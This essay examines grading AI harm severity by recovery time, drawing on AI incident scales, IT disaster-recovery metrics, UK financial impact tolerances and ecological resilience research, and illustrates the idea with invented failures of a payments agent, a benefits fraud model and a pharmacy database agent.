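# Time to recovery as a measure for grading AI harm severity

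## What recovery time measures, and how AI harm is graded now

Recovery time is the time from the start of a harm until the affected person, system or institution returns to a stated baseline. Disaster planners, ecologists and safety engineers have used measures of this kind for decades. People who grade AI harm mostly look at immediate damage, such as the number of deaths, the amount of money lost or the number of records leaked. The proposal to grade AI harm by recovery time borrows from those older fields and from recent work on undoing AI agents' actions. It is not an established AI standard, and no established AI severity scale is based on recovery time alone.

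Two invented failures each affect 200 households and $100,000 on the first day, but the second takes much longer to recover from. In the first, a bank's AI payments agent debits 200 households twice at nine in the morning, $500 each. A clerk notices at noon and switches the agent off, and by six in the evening the bank has reversed every debit and refunded the overdraft fees. In the second, a benefits agency's fraud-detection model wrongly flags 200 households and withholds that day's $500 payment from each. Some of them miss the rent. The agency withdraws the model after a month and pays the arrears in the eighth month, but by then several households have lost their homes, and others have expensive debts and a fraud marker that landlords and lenders can see. The last household recovers after four years.

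*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a real counterpart to the second case. In 2018, journalists discovered that a risk prediction system at the Dutch Tax Authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud and pushed thousands of households into debt.

### The terms

Harm has no settled definition in this field. In *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, Khan and Prithula (2026) say there is no agreed list of harms, and define harm broadly as any adverse effect or damage to individuals, groups, systems or environments, intended or not. Hoffmann and Frase define AI harm more narrowly. Some entity must suffer the harm, and the harm must link directly to an AI system's behaviour, so that it would not have occurred had the system behaved differently. They also separate harm events, which happened, from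 harm issues, which could have happened. Recovery time applies only to events, since harm that did not happen leaves nothing to recover from. Severity is a grade of how bad a harm is compared with others.

Containment means stopping further damage. The bank contained its failure at noon, six hours before recovery. The agency's case is less clear, because withdrawing the model stopped new wrongful flags but interest kept growing for the households already in debt.

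Restoration returns the affected party to the baseline, as when the bank reverses a debit or the agency deletes a fraud marker. Compensation gives the party something of value in place of what has not been or cannot be restored. If the agency sends each household $5,000 in the second year, the money may speed up restoration by letting a family pay off a loan, but recovery is still dated to the family's return to the baseline, not to the payment.

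The baseline is the condition that counts as recovered, which can be either the state before the harm or the state that would have existed without it. The two hardly differ for the bank's customers, because little changes in nine hours, but over four years they can differ greatly. A mother in the second case might have been halfway through a nursing course when the payments stopped. She reaches the first baseline once she has a similar flat and her old income again, but without the harm she would by then have been earning a nurse's wage. The two baselines can also differ in software. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports that restoring earlier copies of files an AI agent had edited also wiped out legitimate work done since. A recovery time therefore means little without a stated baseline. The second baseline is usually fairer but always harder to establish, because nobody can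 observe it.

Harm is irreversible when no available action can restore the baseline on any relevant timescale. A child in the second case who spent two years in temporary housing does not get those years back, whatever the agency pays. Death is the clearest example, and it has no finite recovery time.

Recovery time also doesn't measure how deep a loss is. A household that is $20 a month short for four years and one that is homeless for four years have the same recovery time. They differ in cumulative loss, the shortfall added up over the whole period, which disaster researchers calculate from a recovery curve.

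### The five-level scale

The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades past incidents on a five-level severity scale, and 272 experts used the same scale in a June 2026 study to grade possible future harms. The scale's categories of harm, but not its numerical cut-offs, come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's first taxonomy, from 2021, had five grades, from negligible to critical, defined only in words. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines negligible harm as "minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied" and lists 46 of about a hundred incidents under that grade, more than under any other. In CSET's 2023 framework, Hoffmann and Frase sorted harm into kinds and left severity to future work.

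Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, developed a numerical scale with ten categories of harm, built on CSET's list and ranging from physical harm to privacy infringement. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the scale and a tool that uses a language model to read the reports of each incident and assign a level in each category. The tracker grew out of this work and now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, including three additions: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

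Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a ten-category version in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. For each AI risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 points over the five levels to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. Where a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the study, told them to go by the highest level. These were the cut-offs for three of the ten categories:

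| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a brief local disruption |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Local disruption, up to a city-wide power cut |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services; hospitals cannot function |
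| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power; nationwide internet blackout |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Continental or global collapse |

Each level in the middle of the money column spans a factor of a hundred. After pilot tests, Saeri and colleagues raised the floor of the top level from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap between the top two levels, where a loss of $50 billion would fall.

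The levels only rank severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), an analysis of 1,498 incidents from the tracker, treats them as ordinal ratings, so level 4 is worse than level 2 but not twice as bad. A level also does not mean the same thing in every column. Mylius does not claim that it does, and Saeri and colleagues concede that "authoritarian lock-in", a level 5 entry under democratic norms, may be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million that marks level 5 under physical harm. They may have chosen this example because it is grave for being permanent.

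Both invented failures cost $100,000 and are graded level 2, minor. A rater who reassessed the benefits case after four years might well grade it higher. If lost earnings, interest and moving costs came to $20,000 per household, and the rater accepted them all as direct losses, the total would be $4 million, which is level 3. The rater might also grade it higher under the columns for rights or psychological harm. Raters can therefore account for slow recovery on a scale of magnitude, but only late and only through the losses they think to count.

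### Time words without a clock

The scale already includes time through its adjectives. Level 1 for infrastructure is a "brief, localized disruption", though a city-wide power cut is the usual example of level 2 whether it lasts twenty minutes or two weeks. For the environment, the levels go from at most "minor, reversible damage" at level 1 to "partially reversible" at level 2, "long-term effects" at level 3 and "irreversible habitat damage" at level 4. The environmental column is thus nearly a scale of recoverability, but it gives no durations in days or years. The columns for money and injuries have no time words. A fracture that heals in two months and a spinal injury that never heals can both count as severe injuries without loss of life.

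Other AI scales use the same vocabulary in the same way. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), a system for judging whether an AI model should answer a request, has four levels of harm, ranging from effects that are isolated, reversible and temporary to effects that are systemic, irreversible and persistent. Spread and permanence often do not rise together, so grouping the words this way leaves some harms out. A harm that ruins one person for good is isolated but irreversible, and it fits none of the four levels.

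*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) presents a severity scale for AI agents that use software tools. The scale treats reversibility as a separate property and grades it yes or no, depending on whether the environment offers an operation that restores the prior state. A restore that takes a month therefore counts the same as one that takes a second.

Khan and Prithula come closest to grading harm by time. They sort the duration of harm into short-term, medium-term (one to ten years) and long-term or permanent. But they give no figure for the short-term band, which presumably runs from seconds up to a year, and they assign the bands to types of harm rather than to individual incidents. They rate financial harm "short to medium", so the two invented failures, both financial, get the same rating despite the difference between nine hours and four years.

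### Three forms of the proposal

A severity scale could include recovery time in three ways, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

The most radical option is to make recovery time the only measure. It can be counted in years whether the thing to be repaired is a bank balance, a power grid or a reputation, so a single unit would apply across all the columns that Mylius and Saeri and colleagues could not make equivalent. But the number of people affected would no longer count. If an AI moderation error closes one freelancer's account and she needs fourteen months to rebuild her client list, her case would rank as more severe than an AI error that stops card payments across a whole country for two days. Few people would accept that ranking. Irreversible harms would also all tie for first place, so one death would rank level with a million.

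Grading harm by recovery time is also open to a moral objection. Khan and Prithula compare eleven ethical theories and find that duration matters a lot to utilitarians, because suffering accumulates, but very little in deontological ethics, which judges an act by the duty it breaches. On the deontological view, the bank's refund at six does not change the fact that it wronged its customers at nine that morning.

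A more modest version keeps magnitude and records recovery time beside it. Much of the existing literature leans this way when it lists dimensions of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites a framework of eleven dimensions that lists severity, reversibility and timeframe separately, though the seven dimensions the paper uses for catastrophic risks include neither reversibility nor duration. Recording both figures preserves more information than recording one. It is enough to rank the invented pair, because the failures tie on money and the benefits case is far worse on time. But to rank a level 3 harm with a recovery time of two days against a level 2 harm with a recovery time of four years, somebody has to decide how to weigh recovery time against magnitude.

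The remaining form makes that decision in advance, by rule. A rater grades the harm by magnitude first, then moves it up a tier if recovery takes longer than some cut-off. (A severity tier is a band of harm that carries fixed duties or limits.) With an illustrative cut-off of one year, the bank's error stays at level 2 and the agency's rises to level 3. The rule is easy to apply, and the grade still reflects the number of victims, but the rule is blunt. The money bands are so wide that moving up one tier puts a $100,000 harm alongside losses of $1 million to $100 million. A two-day difference in recovery time, from 364 to 366 days, is also enough to move a harm up a tier.

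In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) present a framework for deciding which AI incidents call for an international response, and it comes close to grading harm by recovery time. Severity counts from level 4 upwards, and irreversible harm across borders is a separate criterion, which they assess in four layers: containment, regaining control, restoring the technical state and restoring the state of society. In their tests, irreversibility helped push two cases of Russian state-linked disinformation into the highest response class. However, the criterion covers whether damage is permanent, not how long repair takes. They considered making duration a separate criterion but folded it into severity and irreversibility, and they describe irreversibility as "not yet operationalised" as a standalone criterion for AI.

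Their tests also found harms that a tier-raising rule should help grade. A wave of sexual deepfakes and the psychological harm linked to chatbots each reached at most level 3 in any single category, although regulators clearly treated both as severe. The framework identified them only by pooling many small cases. If victims take years to recover, the rule would raise such harms to level 4. But Gomez and colleagues class psychological harm from chatbots as a "standing condition", with no discrete onset and no point of resolution. Because the condition has no start or end across a whole population, recovery has to be timed for each person separately.

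## Disaster recovery: when the clock starts and stops

Disaster recovery is the part of IT management that restores systems after a failure. Its practitioners routinely time recoveries, and they use separate terms for intervals that most people would simply call recovery time. The same recovery can take hours or months depending on which interval is measured.

### Six moments in one failure

In another invented case, a pharmacy chain lets an AI agent tidy up its prescription database. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, the agent starts deleting valid repeat prescriptions that it has mistaken for duplicates (onset). Nobody notices until the pharmacies open at 8 a.m. and staff cannot find patients' prescriptions (detection). At 9 a.m. they revoke the agent's access and take the database offline (containment). They restore Sunday's 10 p.m. backup, and the database is working again by 3 p.m. (service restored).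 Staff then have to enter the orders they took on paper during the outage and re-enter everything the backup lacked, which takes until 3 p.m. on Wednesday (backlog cleared).

One order in the backlog is for a man with epilepsy. He runs out of tablets, has a seizure on Tuesday and loses his driving licence for a year. He is the last of the affected people to recover, which he does when he gets his licence back.

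Depending on where the clock starts and stops, the recovery took anything from six hours to a year:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, Monday 9 a.m. | Service restored, Monday 3 p.m. | 6 hours |
| Detection, Monday 8 a.m. | Service restored, Monday 3 p.m. | 7 hours |
| Onset, Monday 2 a.m. | Service restored, Monday 3 p.m. | 13 hours |
| Onset, Monday 2 a.m. | Backlog cleared, Wednesday 3 p.m. | 61 hours |
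| Onset, Monday 2 a.m. | Last affected person recovers | About a year |

An engineer who wants to improve the repair process can reasonably use the six hours. Anyone grading harm should start the clock at onset, because damage builds up before people notice it. Starting at detection also favours organisations that are slow to look. If the chain had noticed the deletions a day later and then worked just as fast, it could still have reported seven hours from detection to restored service, but the time from onset would have been 37 hours.

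The recovery of the man with epilepsy has to be timed separately, because his harm starts on Tuesday, after the chain has already restored its service. Each victim of an incident can have a different recovery time, so a grader has to say which one counts. In the benefits case, for instance, four years is how long the last household took to recover, and a typical household may have taken far less.

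In its 2012 guide to handling computer security incidents, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggested measuring the time from the start of an incident to its discovery, to the first assessment of its impact and to each later stage, such as containment and recovery. An organisation that logs all these times can work out any interval it needs afterwards, so it does not have to choose one in advance. NIST also suggested counting the labour spent on an incident, which differs from elapsed time. If ten people work for six hours, the recovery takes six hours but uses sixty hours of labour.

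The end point is harder to agree on. In NIST's 2012 checklist, staff recover from an incident by returning the affected systems to an operationally ready state and confirming that they work normally. Under *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the 2012 guide, organisations use one set of criteria to decide when to begin recovery and another to declare it over. A log entry for "recovery" may therefore cover only the last phase of an incident. MITRE (2022), a non-profit that does research for the US government, distinguishes recovery to a minimally viable state from recovery to a fully functional one. NIST has pointed out that organisations may bring a system back online in stages, so the gap between the two can be long. All these end points describe systems, so the clock would stop once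 the systems had recovered, even if the man still had no licence.

### Targets and averages

Planners set most of their time limits before anything fails. One such limit, the recovery time objective (RTO), is the longest they are willing to let a system stay down after an interruption. Suppose the pharmacy chain has an RTO of eight hours for its database. Recovery took seven hours from detection and 13 hours from onset, so the chain met its target only if the clock starts at detection.

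A recovery point objective (RPO) is also measured in hours, but it limits how much data a failure may destroy, not how long the repair may take. An RPO of 12 hours means that the chain must always have a usable backup less than 12 hours old. The chain met this target because restoring the 10 p.m. backup lost only the 11 hours of records entered between then and 9 a.m.

Slow detection can also make the chain miss its RPO. If staff had noticed the deletions a day later, Monday night's backup would have been missing the same prescriptions, and the chain would have lost 35 hours of records by going back to Sunday's copy. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for corruption and signs of intrusion before restoring from them, and checking the restored systems before putting them online. Both checks lengthen the recovery, but without them the chain might restore a damaged database and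 have to start again.

Maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) applies to a business process, here filling prescriptions, rather than a single system. It is the longest the process can be disrupted before the damage becomes unacceptable, so it has to cover both the repair and the catching-up afterwards. An MTD of 48 hours and an RTO of eight left the chain 40 hours to clear its backlog. Clearing it took 48 hours, and the whole disruption lasted 55 hours from detection. The chain therefore met the RTO for its database but exceeded the MTD for filling prescriptions by seven hours.

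Mean time to recovery (MTTR) is the average recovery time over a set of past failures. A few long failures can dominate this average. Three failures that took 2, 4 and 54 hours have an MTTR of 20 hours, although none of them took close to 20. MTTR can also stand for mean time to repair, respond or resolve. A team that measures time to respond may stop the clock when an engineer starts work, while one that measures time to resolve may let it run until the cause is gone. If AI developers published MTTRs without stating when the clock starts and stops, much of the difference between their figures could come from their definitions.

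### Adding depth to duration

None of these measures shows how much of a service is missing while the clock runs. Earthquake engineers have one that does. Michel Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure against time. The curve stands at 100 percent before an earthquake, drops when the earthquake strikes and climbs back as people make repairs. The gap between the curve and the 100 percent line is roughly triangular, hence the name resilience triangle, and its area is the cumulative loss:

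cumulative loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Here Q(t) is the percentage of function remaining at time t, t₀ is the moment of the earthquake, and t₁ is the moment of full recovery. The integral adds up the shortfall, 100 − Q(t), over the whole recovery, in units such as percent-hours. If function drops by 60 percent at once and then climbs back steadily over ten hours, the cumulative loss is half of 60 × 10, or 300 percent-hours. Engineers can reduce the loss by limiting the drop or speeding up the repair.

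When function drops and returns in a single step, the triangle becomes a rectangle and the sum is a plain multiplication. Two failures of this kind can have the same area and very different shapes:

| | Deep, short failure | Shallow, long failure |
|---|---|---|
| Function lost | 80% | 10% |
| Recovery time | 5 hours | 40 hours |
| Cumulative loss | 80 × 5 = 400 percent-hours | 10 × 40 = 400 percent-hours |

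The shallow failure is eight times as severe as the deep one if graded by recovery time alone, but only one-eighth as severe if graded by the worst moment alone. The two are equally severe if graded by cumulative loss.

Treating the two failures as equal can still be wrong, because the percentages don't show who loses the service. If the service has 10,000 customers, the deep failure might shut out 8,000 of them for five hours and the shallow one might shut out 1,000 for 40 hours, which is 40,000 customer-hours either way. Most people can put off a payment for five hours, but someone who cannot reach their bank account for 40 may miss the rent. The shallow failure could also mean that one in ten payments fails at random and goes through on the second try, which would be no more than a nuisance to any customer. All three versions have the same cumulative loss, and the two versions of the shallow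 failure also have the same Q(t).

Spare capacity also matters. A call centre that normally has 15 percent more staff than it needs can absorb a 10 percent loss for 40 hours without callers noticing, but it cannot absorb an 80 percent loss for even one hour.

Even so, cumulative loss can include harm that a recovery time leaves out. Suppose the pharmacies open from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and fill 40 percent of their usual orders until the database comes back, a shortfall of 60 percent for seven hours, or 420 percent-hours. From then until Wednesday afternoon they fill 80 percent, because staff are busy with the backlog. This adds 20 percent over 24 opening hours, or 480 percent-hours. More than half of the loss therefore comes after the chain has announced that its service is back.

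The formula requires an end point, t₁, but some systems settle in a new state and never return to 100 percent. Their cumulative loss keeps growing the longer it is measured. Like recovery time, cumulative loss also depends on the choice of baseline.

### Recovery grades in cybersecurity

Some severity schemes outside AI already score recovery, though they mostly grade something other than its length. NIST's 2012 guide had four categories of recoverability:

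| Category | Time to recovery | What the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Predictable | Existing resources |
| Supplemented | Predictable | Additional resources |
| Extended | Unpredictable | Additional resources and outside help |
| Not recoverable | Recovery is impossible | An investigation |

These categories rank incidents by how predictable the recovery time is and how much effort recovery takes. A rebuild that will certainly take the existing staff six months is "regular". A fault is "extended" if the staff need outside help and nobody can tell whether it will be gone by tomorrow or last for weeks. NIST's example of an unrecoverable incident is the theft and public posting of sensitive data.

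NIST also designed the categories for triage, or deciding which incident to work on next. It advised teams to weigh the damage to the organisation's functions and information against the effort of recovery. Ideally, teams would act immediately on an incident that does great damage but takes little effort to repair. When recovery is impossible, prolonged work on the incident makes little sense unless it helps to prevent another. Unrecoverable harm can therefore move down a triage list, but a severity scale for AI harm that borrows these categories would have to place it near the top.

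One clear advantage of NIST's four recoverability categories is that people can apply them early. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in force from April 2017, gave federal agencies one hour to report an incident after their security team identified it. The report had to estimate recoverability using these categories, and the reporting agency could update the estimate later. A security team can often tell within an hour whether it has a clean backup and enough staff, though nobody can measure the recovery time that soon.

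CISA then used the estimate in a severity score. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), analysts rate an incident in eight categories, including functional impact, information impact and recoverability. They multiply each rating by a fixed weight and add the results to get a score between 0 and 100. This method records recovery separately from magnitude and then combines the two, but the fixed weight limits how much recovery can affect the score. If recoverability carried a tenth of the total weight, even an unrecoverable incident could gain at most ten points from it.

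The 2025 revision of NIST's guide keeps recoverability as one of six example factors for prioritising incidents but omits the old table of recoverability categories. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response now change too often for a single static publication. They also report that recovery usually took a day or two at the time of the earlier guide and now often takes weeks or months. With recovery times spread that widely, a scale in days and months would separate incidents better than it would have in 2012.

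The non-profit FIRST maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 includes a metric named Recovery, which describes how well a system can restore its services after an attack. FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, gives the metric three values besides "not defined": Automatic if the system restores its services by itself, User if a person has to step in, and Irrecoverable if the user cannot restore them. These values don't measure how long recovery takes, so a system that restores itself after two days would rate better than one that a technician restarts in a minute.

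Recovery also has no effect on the CVSS score. FIRST made it a supplemental metric, which suppliers may leave out and each organisation may weigh as it likes. Two otherwise identical flaws get the same score even if one is rated Automatic for recovery and the other Irrecoverable. The US National Vulnerability Database, which many organisations consult for CVSS scores, does not assess supplemental metrics, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics*. Leaving recovery out of a universal score makes some sense, because recovery depends heavily on the victim. Recovering from the same flaw may take an hour at a company with tested backups and a month at one without them.

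### Impact tolerances in UK finance

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, requires each firm to set an impact tolerance, or maximum tolerable level of disruption, for every important service it provides to outsiders. The tolerance must include a time limit, such as 24 hours or the end of the day, and firms must consider adding other measures, such as the number or value of interrupted transactions.

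To find the limit, the PRA suggests that a firm assume the service is unavailable for a certain period and judge the consequences. If they are bearable, the firm considers longer periods until it reaches the point where any further disruption would endanger the firm itself, an insurer's policyholders or, for some firms, the financial stability of the UK. In the PRA's example, a firm that sees a risk to financial stability after five days would set its tolerance within five days. The firm must assume that the disruption has happened and ignore its cause and probability. It should then choose RTOs and RPOs, the technical requirements for the systems behind the service, that keep the service within its tolerance.

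A tolerance can also account for depth, as in the PRA's description of one under which a service may not run below a certain percentage of normal capacity for longer than a specified period. If a firm allows no more than four hours below 50 percent of capacity, only the deep failure, which left 20 percent for five hours, breaches the tolerance. If the firm also allows no more than 24 hours below 95 percent, only the shallow failure breaches that second limit. The two failures are the same when measured by cumulative loss, but with a pair of tolerances the firm can detect both and see which limit each one exceeded.

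The tolerance depends partly on whose harm it covers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers and markets, and its *Operational resilience* (2026) sets the limit at the point where further disruption could cause intolerable harm to one or more of the firm's clients, or endanger the financial system or the markets. Firms regulated by both the FCA and the PRA may therefore need two tolerances for one service. For example, a payments failure might cause intolerable harm to clients after one day but threaten the bank only after five. The PRA lets firms work towards the stricter tolerance if they can show that they have considered the PRA's objectives.

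This approach suggests that a rule moving a harm up a tier when recovery passes a cut-off should set a different cut-off for each service, to match the harm more closely. A single cut-off of one year would be far too long for prescriptions and perhaps too short for a photo archive. A grader could still compare services by dividing each one's recovery time by its tolerance. If the tolerance for filling prescriptions were 24 hours, the pharmacy chain's 61 hours would be about two and a half times the limit. No regulator grades incidents this way, and firms that set their own tolerances would have a reason to choose long ones.

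Setting a limit also doesn't ensure that a firm can keep to it. UK firms had until 31 March 2025 to complete the mapping and testing they needed to stay within their tolerances. In its review a year later, the FCA recognised that many would find staying within tolerance difficult in some scenarios, particularly a severe cyber attack or a major outage at a supplier.

The fastest recovery is not always the least harmful. The PRA warns that continuing a service can do more damage than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot be sure that the underlying data are correct. It does not want tolerances to force firms into inappropriate actions. If the pharmacy chain had put its database back online at 10 a.m. without checking the backup, it would have reported a recovery five hours shorter, but some patients might have received the wrong medicine.

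## Ecology: return time, tipping points and incomplete recovery

Unlike engineers restoring a database, ecologists often don't know which state they want a damaged system to return to, because a lake or a grassland changes from year to year and may have several stable states. They therefore ask whether the system will return at all, as well as how long it will take, and they use the word "resilience" for both questions.

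One meaning of resilience is the speed at which a system returns to equilibrium, the state it stays in when nothing disturbs it. Ecologists often cite Stuart Pimm for this meaning. In *The complexity and stability of ecosystems* (1984), he observed that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about whether complex ecosystems are more stable than simple ones, partly because they meant different things by "stability".

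In the other sense, resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it changes to a different state. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, described a "domain of attraction", the range of conditions from which a system returns to the same equilibrium. The usual picture is a ball in a bowl. The steepness of the sides determines how fast the ball rolls back, and the width of the bowl determines how far it can be pushed before it rolls out. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, named the speed of return "engineering resilience" and the size of the tolerable disturbance "ecological resilience".

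A system can gain one kind of resilience while losing the other. In parts of Africa, wild herds used to graze the grasslands in intense bursts, which preserved a mix of productive grasses and deep-rooted grasses that survive drought. Cattle ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing. According to Holling, this favours the productive grasses and raises the land's yield for a while, but a drought the land would once have survived can then turn it into shrubland. Someone who timed only the land's recovery from small disturbances might have judged it healthy.

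### The return-time equation

The simplest model of recovery assumes that a system returns faster the further it is from equilibrium:

dx/dt = −λx

Here x is the distance from equilibrium, t is time in years, and λ (lambda) is the rate of return per year. The solution is x(t) = x₀e^(−λt), where x₀ is the distance just after the shock. The distance never quite reaches zero, so an ecologist has to choose a fraction p of the original damage that is small enough to ignore. Setting x(t) equal to px₀ gives the return time:

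t = ln(1/p) / λ

For 95 percent recovery, p is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 3, so the return time is about 3/λ. Many ecologists use 1/λ instead, as *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) does. At time 1/λ, the system has recovered from about 63 percent of the damage.

| Rate of return, λ | 1/λ | 95% recovery | 99% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 2 years | 6 years | 9 years |
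| 0.05 a year | 20 years | 60 years | 92 years |

*Return times and resilience*, a critique of Pimm's approach, points out that the formula for t does not include x₀, the size of the shock. If λ is 0.5, a system displaced by 10 units and one displaced by 80 both take six years to undo 95 percent of the damage. If recovery instead means coming within a fixed distance of equilibrium, such as one unit, they take 4.6 and 8.8 years. Anyone who grades harm by recovery time would have to say which rule they are using, because when "95 percent of victims" are restored, the other 5 percent could be any number of people.

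The equation also assumes that repair speeds up in proportion to the damage, but an agency with a fixed number of caseworkers cannot speed up this way. If it can correct 50 files a week, 200 wrongful decisions take four weeks to correct and 20,000 take almost eight years.

A bigger problem is that the equation has only one equilibrium, so the system always comes back. *Return times and resilience* adds a boundary beyond which it does not. A simple illustration is dx/dt = −λx(1 − x/100), which puts the boundary at 100 units. With λ at 0.5, the times for 95 percent recovery are:

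| Size of shock | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 years |
| 90 | 10.5 years |
| 99 | 15.1 years |
| Over 100 | Never |

Near the boundary the pull back towards equilibrium is weak, so the system stays there for a while before it returns. A long recovery time alone therefore does not show whether the system always recovers slowly or normally recovers fast but nearly crossed the boundary this time.

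### Hysteresis

A shallow lake can settle into one of two states, clear or murky. In clear water, plants on the lake bed get enough light to grow, and they help keep the water clear. If too many nutrients flow in from farms or sewage, algae cloud the water and the plants die, after which the murky state sustains itself. The point at which the lake shifts from clear to murky is called a tipping point.

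Removing the cause of a shift does not necessarily bring the old state back, a property known as hysteresis. In an invented example, a lake turns murky when the inflow of phosphorus passes ten tonnes a year. Holding the inflow at nine tonnes would have kept the lake clear, but once murky it may not clear until the inflow falls to four. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe this asymmetry and warn that it can make a shift practically impossible to reverse within the time that managers have.

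The benefits case is similar. A payment of $500 on the first day would have kept a family in its home. Once the family has lost the home, its problems make one another harder to solve, and neither paying the same $500 nor withdrawing the model restores its earlier situation.

But slow recovery after the cause is gone doesn't prove hysteresis. Holling's 1973 review describes lakes that gradually improved after people diverted the sewage, and links their slowness to nutrients stored in the sediment. A few years after the sewage stops, it may be hard to tell whether a lake is recovering slowly or stuck.

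Recovery time also depends on what we assume people will do. A lake stuck in a degraded state never recovers if managers only undo the last increase in nutrients, but it might recover in ten years if they cut the inflow much further, in which case the harm is reversible. Holling (1996) adds that even deliberate intervention may fail once an ecosystem has shifted to a different state.

### Slowing down as a warning

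*Time scale of resilience loss* explains that managers rarely know where a tipping point is before they reach it, because the critical level of nutrients or fishing is hard to estimate and differs among ecosystems that seem alike. Many researchers instead look for critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small shocks as it approaches certain kinds of tipping point. In the equation, λ falls towards zero, so the return time 1/λ grows without limit.

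Researchers can look for this without causing shocks, because weather and chance constantly disturb an ecosystem. When an ecosystem recovers slowly, each measurement is more like the one before it. For a system that follows the simple equation under random disturbance, the correlation between one year's reading and the next year's is e^(−λ), or 0.61 when λ is 0.5 and 0.95 when λ is 0.05. Readings also tend to vary more widely when recovery is slow, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded.

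*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known field test, which changed the food web of an entire lake. The lake was initially full of small fish and had 39 adult largemouth bass, which are predators. The researchers added 42 more bass in 2008 and 2009, and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. The bass bred, the small fish declined, and by August 2010 the lake resembled its bass-dominated neighbour. The team tracked chlorophyll, a measure of algae, and estimated its rate of return over the preceding 28 days. The rate was close to zero for much of July 2009, more than a year before the change was complete.

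This is good evidence that the signal can occur outside a computer model. However, Carpenter and colleagues say they created ideal conditions for finding it by changing the lake slowly, measuring it often and comparing it with another lake. They also did not test whether acting on the warning could have stopped the change.

In a later experiment, researchers gradually added nutrients to one lake and stopped when its readings crossed limits they had set in advance as warning signs. The growth of algae then quickly declined. Another lake that continued to receive nutrients had a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom, according to the University of Virginia, whose scientist Michael Pace led the study.

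*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 229 papers that had applied early warning signals, mostly based on critical slowing down, to real data. About 68 percent reported success, only 3 percent reported failure, and most of the rest reported mixed results. Dakos and colleagues advise caution about the success rate because many of the studies took place in simple or controlled systems, most looked for a signal after a tipping point was known to have occurred, and journals tend to favour positive results.

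A harder test gave much worse results. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) used long records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes, including periods when no tipping point was approaching. Only four of the 18 combinations of lake and plankton type met their criteria for a critical transition, a jump between stable states at a tipping point. They then chose the data processing that gave each method its best chance of predicting those transitions. The best method classified 59 percent of cases correctly with monthly data and 71 percent with yearly data, but the margins of error included 50 percent, the rate expected by chance. One version of a machine learning model detected 92 percent of the transitions in monthly data, but raised a false alarm in 80 percent of the other cases.

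This is partly because many abrupt changes have no gradual lead-up to detect. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list megafires that destroy forests and single hot spells that bleach reefs as shocks that give no such warning. A system can also tip because conditions change too fast for it to adjust, or because random fluctuations push it past the tipping point. In some models, recovery even speeds up before the change. Recovery can also slow before changes that are smooth and reversible. Slowing recovery is a reason to look more closely at a system, but it does not show when a collapse will happen, and a system that recovers at its normal speed may still collapse.

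### How often damaged ecosystems recover

Two large reviews of how long recovery takes in practice leave rather different impressions. Jones and Schmitz (2009), in *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems*, compiled 240 studies of ecosystems after logging, oil spills, farming, overfishing and other large disturbances. They recorded how long each measured variable, such as the number of species or the amount of a nutrient, took to return to its earlier state. In 83 studies every variable recovered, in 90 some did, and in 67 none did.

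The variables that recovered took about ten years on average in most types of ecosystem and 42 years in forests, which were the slowest. Averages by cause of damage were usually 20 years or less, with a maximum of 56 years for ecosystems that had suffered several disturbances at once. Jones and Schmitz found these figures hopeful because others had predicted that recovery would take centuries.

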